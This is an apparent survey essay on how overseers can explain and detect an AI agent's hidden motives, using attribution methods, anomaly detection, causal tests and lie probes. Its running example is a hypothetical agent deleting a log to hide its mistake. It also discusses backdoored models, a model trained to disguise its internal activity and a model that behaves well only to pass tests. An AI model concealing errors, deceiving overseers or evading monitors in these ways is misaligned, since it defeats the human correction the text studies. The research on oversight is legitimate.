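Critics often object that contributions depend on an arbitrary baseline. In Model A, a is how full the disk is and b is whether the log records a mistake. Both are 1 in this run. An overseer might compare it with a run in which the log records no mistake and the disk is empty, half full or full.

| Baseline (a, b) | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients: disk, mistake | Shapley values: disk, mistake |
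|---|---|---|---|
| Empty disk (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Half-full disk (1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Full disk (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Integrated gradients gives the mistake twice as much credit as the disk when the baseline is a half-full disk, but no credit when the baseline is a full disk. The full-disk baseline differs from the actual run only in b, so the contribution of b is the effect of removing the mistake from the log, which is zero. A contribution score can therefore miss an overdetermined motive in the same way a but-for test does, if the baseline already contains the other motive.

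Language models allow even more choices of baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists zeros, padding tokens, average word embeddings and unrelated text, and warns that the choice can change the scores greatly. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes output to a model's internal components, using their activity on a second prompt as the baseline.

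Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend baselines by arguing that when people blame a cause, they already compare what happened with what would have happened without it. On this view, a baseline makes the overseer's question precise. For example, an overseer might ask why the agent deleted the log when it would have kept it on an empty disk. It would be odd to ask why the agent deleted the log when it would also have deleted it on a full disk, because there is no difference to explain. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that keeping completeness while dropping the baseline leads to a contradiction. Ablation requires a choice similar to choosing a baseline.

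These replies show that baselines are legitimate, but someone who wants to excuse the agent could still choose the full disk as the baseline. Overseers can guard against this by choosing the baseline before they see the scores and by reporting results for several baselines. To find a hidden motive, they need a baseline that lacks every other motive strong enough to produce the act, so they still have to do some of the guesswork that sensitivity testing requires.

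### Passing credit back through the network

Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, a property called implementation invariance. The two server agents give the same output for every input, so these methods must give their inputs the same scores. To tell the agents apart, the overseer has to look at the steps between input and output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each added to its input. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. Other versions of the method divide relevance by other rules.

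The basic rule has trouble with Model A. A network can compute Model A as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. The final output of 1 then comes entirely from the constant outside the ReLU, so the rule assigns all the relevance to that constant and none to a or b. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

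DeepLIFT avoids this by passing back differences from the baseline. At the baseline, the ReLU's input and output are both 1. Moving to the actual input lowers the ReLU's input by 2 and its output by 1, so each unit of the fall in its input accounts for half a unit of the fall in its output. Since a and b each lowered the ReLU's input by 1, each gets a credit of 1/2.

DeepLIFT can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For inputs of 0 or more, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) always have the same output. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider this a defect of DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, since training may produce one network or the other by chance. But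 an overseer who wants to know how this agent reached its decision needs an explanation that depends to some extent on the implementation. It is hard to distinguish a meaningful difference, such as which check ran first, from one that only rearranges the arithmetic.

Relevance propagation, whose rules are designed to divide credit for an output, can also help to estimate what would change that output. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use a shortcut called attribution patching. They run the model on two prompts, take the difference in each component's activity, and multiply it by the gradient of the output. This covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates can be poor in deep networks for the same reason that gradients fail in Model A. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) introduces relevance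 patching, which keeps the same procedure but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

### Contributions inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, whose structure makes some contributions to the output easy to read. Attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward blocks process the information at each word. Every head and block adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the model's last step converts this total into a score for each possible next word.

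Because the total is a sum, an overseer can calculate how much each component added to a word's score. This is called direct output attribution, or often direct logit attribution. If the agent's score for "delete" is 4 points above its score for "keep", one head might contribute 3 points to that gap, one block 2, and everything else −1. The model rescales the total before the last step, so the calculation uses the scale from the actual run. The method counts only what a component adds directly, so an early head that detected the mistake and passed that information to a later head may show no contribution.

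Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, also trace the indirect routes. The researchers first train a second network to re-express the feed-forward blocks' computation as learned features, each of which ideally responds to something recognisable, such as an error message. For a single prompt, they then fix the attention patterns (which earlier words each head reads, and how strongly) and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the run. Each feature's contribution to a later feature's input is then its activity multiplied by a fixed weight, and these contributions add up to that input, apart from constants. The overseer can follow the largest contributions back from the output to the words of the prompt.

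Learned features never reproduce the model's activity exactly, so the graph also contains error terms for whatever they miss. These terms let the overseer see how much of the explanation is missing, as completeness was meant to do. For example, if half of the push towards "delete" comes from error terms, half of the explanation is missing.

Critics object that freezing parts of the network hides how those parts were set. Suppose an attention head's output is a·b, where a is how strongly the head attends to the log entry and b is the information it copies from there. Both are 1, and the baseline is 0. Freezing the attention at 1 reduces the output to b, which then receives all the attribution. Integrated gradients on the full product gives a and b 1/2 each. If a comes from the agent's search for evidence against itself, the frozen graph would show that the log entry led to the deletion but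 not why the agent was looking for it, which may be the most incriminating part.

This gap is serious, but an overseer can partly fill it by explaining the attention separately. How strongly a head attends to an earlier word depends on a score that measures how well a list of numbers from the current word matches a list from the earlier one. Each list is approximately a sum of features, so the score divides into contributions from pairs of features, plus an error term. If each word has 50 active features, there are 2,500 feature pairs for one head and one pair of words. The overseer must also compare the score with those of all the other words, since the head's attention is divided among them. A standard graph leaves this information out, and recovering it, though possible in principle, takes much more work.

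### Whether an output came about in the usual way

All these methods leave the overseer with a list of contributions to interpret. Paul Christiano proposed a way to use the question of what produced an output without fully understanding the answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which he wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the training examples, whenever the diamond stays on camera, it does so because it is still in the vault. The model now predicts that the diamond will stay on camera in a new situation. The diamond may still be there, or a thief may swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so the overseer has to find out whether this prediction arose in the same way as the normal ones.

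Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that the model's normal reasons do not account for. Let f(x) be some measure of the model's output, E[f] its average over a set of trusted inputs, and x* a new input. The normal reasons are those that explain why f varies over the trusted inputs, and the overseer wants to know how much of the gap f(x*) − E[f] they account for. This is a contribution question in which the baseline is the trusted average and the gap is divided among reasons instead of features. If the gap is 10 and the normal reasons account for only 2, the output is suspect. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, so it can flag a strange input that the model handles in the normal way and miss an ordinary input that the model handles in a strange way.

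One of ARC's suggested test cases resembles Model A. A model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true, and the overseer wants to know which statement it believed. If it believed both, changing either belief alone would leave the answer the same.

Christiano hoped this approach would also catch a model that behaves well in training only to survive and pursue other aims later. Such a model would use the same knowledge of the world before and after it turned against its overseers. But during training its answers would vary because its beliefs varied, and afterwards they would vary because different lies suited its strategy. A detector that could distinguish these mechanisms would let the overseer shut the model down at the first lie.

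The trusted examples may include a few bad ones. ARC proposes choosing a small fraction ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons in the training data. The overseer considers every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour, and flags the new output if any of these sets fails to explain it. This is deliberately cautious and can raise false alarms. If ε is 1% and there are 100 equally common good reasons, the overseer could drop any one of them and still explain 99% of the behaviour, so it would flag an output that arose from only that reason.

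New good behaviour causes a worse problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a fake and a clever defence against a thief are equally abnormal reasons for the diamond to stay on camera. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. Both readings come from the diamond being safe if the defence succeeds, but not if a thief tampers with the camera and the plate separately.

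All of this requires a definition of "reason", which Christiano acknowledged was missing. *Heuristic Arguments*, a later talk on this approach, describes one way to supply it. Researchers would search for features of the model's activity that explain why it did well on the trusted inputs, then use only those features to predict how well it does on the new input. If the features predict the good result, the model probably got it in the usual way.

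### Tests of anomaly detection

Researchers have tested simpler detectors on models with a known odd behaviour. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal output a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models to answer questions correctly if the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule if it named Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that an early anomaly detector had an average score of 0.95, but a detector could do well on this task just by spotting the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and were then tested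 on hard questions with names they had not encountered.

When judging one output at a time, the best detector averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. When detectors could first use a batch of unlabelled test outputs, the best scores rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Scores were about as high on questions where the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer. This result is the most relevant to asking what produced an output, because the answer to such a question cannot show how the model reached it. However, the prompts still contained different kinds of names, so the detectors may have detected the name instead of the reasoning. The larger set of names made detection harder on many of the datasets, which suggests that names had helped the detectors.

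Detectors also failed outright on some Llama tasks. They averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic questions but only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although Llama had learned the faulty rule for both of these last two tasks. Johnston and colleagues also built detectors from sensitivity scores, in this case the estimated effects of ablating each attention head. Overall, these did no better than detectors that only compared the model's internal activity with its normal activity. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* announced that the group was giving the work lower priority.

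Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to Christiano's question by testing how well trusted examples explain a new output. They repeatedly make small random changes to the model's weights. Each time, they record how strongly the altered model still favours the original output on the new input, and how well it does on each trusted example. If these measures rise and fall together, the new output and the trusted ones depend on the same weights, and so probably on the same mechanism. If the correlation is weak, they flag the output. The method measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, but Keenan and colleagues use it to work out what produced the output.

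They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. When the trigger was a short tag in the prompt and the response was a fixed hostile sentence, their method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on two models. In a harder version, where the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on internal activity scored 0.76. On a model trained to disguise its internal activity, it scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91.

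These scores are far better than EleutherAI's, but the task was easier in one respect, since anyone who read the hostile sentence would know that something was wrong. The image experiments are a fairer test of whether the method can detect what produced an output. In them, a trigger made the model give some pictures a wrong label that was correct for other pictures, and the method still separated the two groups. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, its best version for judging images one at a time had an average defence rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing method. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and combines the attacks stopped with the accuracy lost. Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the value that gave the highest rating, which an overseer who didn't know the attacks could not do. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the lead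 was smaller, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

The method also needs examples in which the overseer trusts the mechanism as well as the output, which may be hard to arrange for the models that cause most concern. If a model answered every trusted example honestly only to pass its tests, that motive would count as normal, and the detector would have nothing to flag until the motive led the model to behave differently.

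## The case for one causal test that covers both questions

Changing the disk or the log can't distinguish the two server agents, because both delete the log whenever the disk is full or the log records a mistake. An overseer with access to the agents' internals can distinguish them by removing the mistake from the log and rerunning each agent, while holding the disk check at whatever result it had in the original run. The agent that reads the log first never reached the disk check in that run, so the check stays off and the agent now keeps the log. The agent that checks the disk first had found the disk full, so it deletes the log again.

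This test identifies what would change the output, and in doing so shows what produced it. Its defenders therefore regard sensitivity and contribution explanations as partial answers to one causal question. They want the overseer to ask whether a factor was necessary for the output and whether it was sufficient.

### Holding the second rock still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed this kind of test in 2001 as a definition of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event. They describe a situation with variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on it. Mothilal and Tan point out that a trained model already has this form, because its input features determine the values in its layers, which determine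 the output.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, applies the idea to Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. The equations are:

- Suzy hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy hits if Billy throws and Suzy doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if Suzy hits or Billy hits.

| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
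| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, "Billy hits" held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's backup throw would have shattered the bottle without hers. But Billy's rock did not hit, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

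In this version of the definition, a set of factors caused an outcome if three conditions hold. First, the factors and the outcome both occurred. Second, a change to the factors would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller subset of these factors meets the first two conditions.

The versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 also let the other variables take values they did not have. For instance, if we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw. Supposing that Suzy doesn't throw would likewise make Billy's throw a cause, so these versions add a sufficiency condition, which requires the supposed cause to still produce the outcome when other variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because it doesn't break the bottle when Suzy doesn't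 throw and "Billy hits" returns to its actual value of 0.

The first server agent has the same equations, with the mistake in place of Suzy's throw and the full disk in place of Billy's. In the second agent the roles are reversed. The test therefore gives different causes for two agents that behave identically on every input. Changing the inputs or computing Shapley values could not distinguish them. To run the test, the overseer has to find the part of the network that carries the result of the disk check and patch in its activity from the original run.

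### Causes, parts of causes and responsibility

In Model A, neither input takes effect before the other. When its inputs can only be 0 or 1, it matches one of Halpern's examples, in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. The 2001 and 2005 versions count each input as a cause, because we may set b to 0, and then the output depends on a. The 2015 version doesn't allow this. With b at its actual value of 1, changing a makes no difference, so only the pair of a and b counts as a cause. Halpern calls each input "part of a cause" and remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this version.

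Under the 2015 version, only the pair is a cause when either input would have been enough. When both inputs are needed, as in the product a·b, each is a cause by itself under every version. An overseer can therefore use the 2015 version to tell whether two motives were each enough or only enough together. Contribution scores can't show this difference, because they are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases.

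Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the 2001 definition into a score. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the factor. In Model A, one change is enough, namely setting b to 0, so the responsibility of a is 1/2. In the product it is 1, since no change is needed. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

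Responsibility and contribution are both 1/2 in Model A only by coincidence. Responsibility measures how close the situation was to one in which the factor would have been decisive, and it doesn't divide the outcome among the factors. The eleven voters' responsibilities add up to 11/6, while their Shapley values would be 1/11 each and add up to 1.

An overseer who is unsure how the agent works can average responsibility over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern describe ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is the responsibility they should have expected before firing. An overseer who thinks it 70% likely that the agent read the log first could give the mistake an expected responsibility of 0.7. Neither score measures what the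 agent intended, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out.

### Asking both questions at once

A factor is necessary if the output is lost without it, and sufficient if the factor alone secures the output. The two simple models have opposite answers:

| | Model A | Product a·b |
|---|---|---|
| Is a necessary? | No | Yes |
| Is a sufficient? | Yes | No |
| Causes, 2001 and 2005 versions | Each input | Each input |
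| Causes, 2015 version | Only the pair | Each input |
| Responsibility of a | 1/2 | 1 |
| Contribution of a, baseline 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Testing for sufficiency makes overdetermined motives much easier to find. If an agent has n motives and each is enough alone, the overseer can find them all in n runs by keeping one motive at a time and removing the rest. Removing motives one at a time would reveal none of them. Both tests still miss some cases, such as the 11–0 vote, where no single vote is necessary or sufficient.

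Sufficiency also shows only that a factor can cause an output. A recorded mistake is sufficient to make the second server agent delete the log, but it did not contribute when the agent found the disk full and deleted the log without reading it. The overseer still needs the internal test to rule out the mistake as a cause.

### What connects the two families

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show that Shapley values are calculated from measures of sufficiency. For a model with a yes-or-no output, the value v(S) of a set of features is the probability that the output stays the same when those features keep their values and the others come from a reference distribution. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the features already present, across all orders of adding features.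 In Model A, feature *a* raises sufficiency only when it is added first, and in the product only when it is added second. Both averages are 1/2, so the Shapley value doesn't show this difference.

Watson and colleagues likewise describe counterfactual examples as the smallest changes sufficient to produce the opposite output. On this account, both families of explanation identify sufficient conditions, one for the actual output and the other for a different output.

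Logic connects the two kinds of explanation more tightly. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and flipping if changing only those features can alter the output. Every sufficient set must share a feature with every flipping set, because otherwise one could fix the first and change the second, and the output would have to both stay the same and change. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the full result. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal flipping set, where minimal means that no feature can be dropped, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped.

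In Model A with inputs of 0 or 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {a} and {b}, and the only minimal flipping set is {a, b}. The smallest sets that overlap with {a, b} are {a} and {b}, and the smallest set that overlaps with both {a} and {b} is {a, b}. For the product, the only minimal sufficient set is {a, b}, and the minimal flipping sets are {a} and {b}. Watson and colleagues found the product's pattern in a neural network that wrongly labelled the review "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough for the positive label, and replacing any one of them with "plate" made the label negative.

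It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal flipping set. This strongly supports the single-question view, because an overseer with the complete list of either kind could work out the other. However, the two server agents have the same sufficient and flipping sets, so an overseer can't use this result to distinguish them unless the sets include internal variables. The result also requires complete lists, and most explanation methods return only one set or one ranking.

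Rankings from the two families agree only under stricter conditions. One can turn counterfactual examples into attributions by collecting several and counting how often each feature changes. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that these counts equal Shapley values if:

- the Shapley values use the same counterfactual examples as their baseline;
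- both methods look only at the model's yes-or-no decision, not the score behind it;
- each example splits a total credit of 1 equally among the features it changes;
- every change in an example is needed, so that undoing any of them restores the original decision.

Model A meets these conditions with the example a = 0, b = 0, and both methods give 1/2 to each input. Albini and colleagues also show what happens when the counterfactual example includes unnecessary changes. Their model outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and either x₂ is 1 or x₃ and x₄ both are. In the original input every feature is 1, and the counterfactual example changes x₁ through x₅ to 0. Counting gives each of the five features a score of 1/5, although the model doesn't use x₅. Their Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

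Ordinary counterfactual examples often contain unneeded changes. When Albini and colleagues removed these changes on three financial and census datasets, the rank correlation between the counting method's rankings before and after ranged from 0.03 to 0.77. So although the equivalence is real, an overseer who runs the usual tools should not expect them to agree.

### How highly ranked features fare

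Mothilal and Tan tested whether the features ranked highest by two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, are necessary or sufficient. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on inputs near the one being explained. To test necessity, they took 200 inputs from each dataset and tried to flip the model's decision by changing only one of the top three features. To test sufficiency, they tried to flip it by changing anything except that feature.

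In German-Credit, a dataset with 20 features about loan applicants, changing one top feature flipped the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three flipped it almost every time. Fixing a top feature hardly ever prevented a flip in German-Credit or in Adult-Income, a census dataset, so sufficiency scores were near 0 in both. The exception on necessity was LendingClub's loan grade, which LIME ranked first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When Mothilal and Tan asked for a single example and used LIME's ranking, changing the grade alone could nearly always flip the decision. But even the grade's sufficiency was below 20% with their main search method.

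The fourth dataset came from hospital emergency departments and had 222 features. A neural network predicted whether each patient would be admitted. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many flips as changing its first or second, partly because LIME often ranked the nurse's severity rating third.

These tests are demanding because one feature out of 20 will rarely guarantee a decision while the other 19 vary freely, and comparing one feature with the 17 outside the top three favours the 17. The results show that an overseer can't infer from a feature's high rank that it is necessary or sufficient for a decision, though they don't show that the attributions were wrong as measures of contribution.

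Images give a clearer case of one explanation leaving out a second cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) studied a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. Small sufficient sets of pixels covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them, since one visible bleed was enough for the network's answer. Necessary sets, whose removal returned the output to its baseline, included at least part of every bleed. On 20 scans, integrated gradients and three other existing methods often found sufficient sets but never small necessary ones. The paper's remedy is to search for a set that minimises

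α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap).

The sufficiency gap is how far the output moves when only the set remains, and the necessity gap is how far the output stays from the baseline when the set is removed. With α at 1/2, the search found sets that met both standards, though they were larger. The larger set is more useful to an overseer who wants to know every motive for a deletion.

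Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests on the reasons that language models cite for their own decisions. Across eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models, they compared each model's ranking of its top three factors with the factors' measured effects. On a task called advisor recommendation, the average rank correlation was 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. On prompt monitoring, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In 58% of the advisor responses, some factor that the model hadn't cited was more necessary than the weakest one it had. On prompt monitoring, this was true of 26% of responses for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. The cited reasons give an overseer some information, but how much depends on the task and on which of the two questions the overseer asks.

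### Which contingencies to allow

The result of the Halpern-Pearl test depends on which hypothetical situations, or contingencies, it allows. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concedes that the original rules allowed too many and that equations alone don't settle what caused what. Even the 2005 rules give odd results. Suppose candidate A gets 17 votes, candidate B gets 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Each of B's two supporters then counts as a cause of A's victory, because the rules allow a contingency in which eight of A's voters switch to C, and a B supporter who also switched to C would then create a tie.

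The choice matters most when one cause is stronger than another. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 rules, B is a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing. Likewise, a weak motive to hide the mistake might count as a cause of the deletion only if the overseer is allowed to consider a half-full disk. Users of contribution methods make the same choice when they pick a baseline.

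Halpern's 2008 solution excludes contingencies that are less normal than what happened, which requires a judgment about what is normal. The 2015 version avoids most of the need for that judgment by holding variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, company A is the only cause, and B's supporters no longer count as a cause of A's victory.

But the 2015 verdicts still depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add a variable to Model A, "the mistake alone triggers deletion", which is 1 only if the mistake is recorded and the disk isn't full. The agent now deletes the log if the disk is full or this new variable is 1, so it behaves as before. In the actual run the new variable is 0, and if we hold it at 0, emptying the disk saves the log. The full disk is therefore now a cause by itself, and the mistake isn't part of any cause. Someone who wanted to excuse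 the agent could choose to model it this way.

Halpern defends this result on the grounds that choosing the variables is a way of saying which differences in mechanism we care about, but that doesn't help an overseer much. A better reply is that a neural network's variables aren't entirely up to the person describing it. The overseer can look for a component that is active only when there is a mistake and the disk has room. If there is none, the excuse doesn't describe how this agent works. This leaves less freedom than a choice of baseline does, although the overseer must still choose a level of description.

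Holding a component at its old value can also create a situation that would never arise. Chockler and Halpern note that Suzy's responsibility is 1 if we allow the situation where Billy throws and misses, but falls to 1/2 if we rule it out because Billy's aim is perfect. Freezing one part of a network while the rest responds to a new input may likewise put the network in a state that no real input produces, so its output may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

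### The size of the search

As with ablation, the search grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single factor is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. One calculation can check a claim that names the variables to hold and the change to make, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. An overseer can therefore prove that hiding the mistake was a cause by finding one suitable set, but failing to find one doesn't clear the agent.

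Attribution methods also have this problem. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant at all is NP-hard, even for very simple classifiers. Computing any score that reliably separates relevant from irrelevant features is therefore at least as hard. Methods that run quickly either approximate the answer or solve an easier problem.

Because sufficient and flipping sets overlap, the sufficient sets can be calculated from the flipping sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this is often faster than finding the sufficient sets directly. The calculation is also NP-hard, but modern solvers can handle it in practice.

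An overseer can also limit the search to causes above a chosen level of responsibility. A 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words, so testing the removal of every word and every pair takes about half a million runs. This takes a lot of computation but is possible, unlike testing all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of words. If removals are the only changes allowed, any cause missed by testing single words and pairs has a responsibility of at most 1/3.

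Watson and colleagues, whose method goes through every subset of features, recommend grouping the features first. They reduced emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, which leaves roughly a thousand subsets. They add that people can't use an explanation with dozens of causes anyway. Grouping works well for emails because anyone can see the parts. In a large network, the overseer has to discover the parts first, and a grouping that put the log check and the disk check into one unit would hide the difference between the two server agents.

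## The case that neither question identifies deception

Suppose an overseer finds the right parts inside the server agent and, by patching them, shows that the recorded mistake caused the deletion. The overseer still doesn't know whether the agent was hiding anything. The agent may have learned during training to delete any log that contains errors, regardless of who might read it. The same test would give the same result on an agent that wanted to keep its mistake from the overseer.

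Sceptics about both kinds of explanation think such cases reveal a general problem. Attributions identify features and components, whereas deceiving someone or pursuing a goal is something an agent does. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, call these the algorithmic and intentional levels of description. The first covers how a system works, and the second treats the system as having beliefs and desires, as we do when we predict that a dog will go to its bowl because it wants food and believes there is some there. They expect that even much better knowledge of a model's mechanisms would not give us a reliable deception detector until someone works out how the two levels relate.

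### What strategic deception requires

Their concern is strategic deception, in which a model plans its deceptive actions. A model that has learned always to call the sky green doesn't qualify, because it would do so whoever was listening. A strategic deceiver acts on what it believes other people think and how it expects them to react. Angelou and Smith break this down into capacities that a model would probably need:

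- a model of the world, so that it can predict the results of its actions, even if wrongly;
- a model of itself, including whether it is in training, under test or in real use;
- a model of what its users believe and want;
- the ability to pursue a goal over a long time;
- the ability to hide its reasoning, if someone monitors its chain of thought.

An intentional state doesn't have to match any single component of a network, though some do. Many chat models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that reliably makes them refuse a request, so reading that pattern shows whether the model has decided to refuse. Angelou and Smith call this a simple correspondence and describe three alternatives. Deception might consist of layers of simpler states, with only the simplest matching components. The network might represent the same fact in several overlapping ways, perhaps depending on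 how the user phrases a question. Or there may be nothing to read off, as with a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from the whole search and isn't stored in any one place.

If deception has many parts or several copies, the overseer will take longer to find it but can still use causal tests. The chess case is worse, because the overseer could measure the effect of every step in the chess search without finding one that was the intention. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a similar chess example but concede that this exact mechanism isn't very plausible for language models.

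Angelou and Smith suggest studying the capacities separately. Models probably use many of them in harmless work, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. Experiments could then test which capacities have simple correspondences. For each one that doesn't, researchers could train a classifier to detect when the model is using it, without fully understanding how the capacity works. Angelou and Smith admit they have no clear research programme if deception itself turns out to be like the chess program's knowledge.

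In the discussion of Angelou and Smith's essay, one reader objected that an imperfect method can still be useful. The reader said that researchers had already caught some models saying one thing while their internal activity represented another as true, and that detectors for such cases are useful without a general theory of intentions. Angelou and Smith agreed that some states may have simple correspondences and objected only to assuming that all of them do. Smith also allowed that a classifier trained on examples might not need the theory, but someone still has to decide which examples are deceptive.

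### Deciding which examples are deceptive

Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

Language models make deception harder to identify because they readily play roles. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing its own ramrod posture. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts from this benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Prompts can also change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning, so its false statements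 about itself may have been honest.

These problems also affect the behavioural definitions of intention and deception. An overseer who promises the coding model approval means to change only its incentives, but the promise may start a role-play or change the model's other beliefs. Smith and colleagues still recommend such tests, because they attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. They therefore agree with defenders of sensitivity about what counts as evidence, but doubt that anyone has yet collected enough of it to label examples confidently.

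### Reading an internal state directly

An overseer can also set both questions aside and try to read from a model's activity whether it believes its own statement. A probe is a small classifier that takes this activity as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w·h + b,

where h is the list of numbers at one point in the network, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that lies score high and honest statements low. The model computes h anyway, so a probe costs very little to run.

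Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem of intent by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes are false. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, each with enough information to tell whether the assistant's last statement is false. In many, the assistant answers a question and then has to say whether its answer was accurate. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

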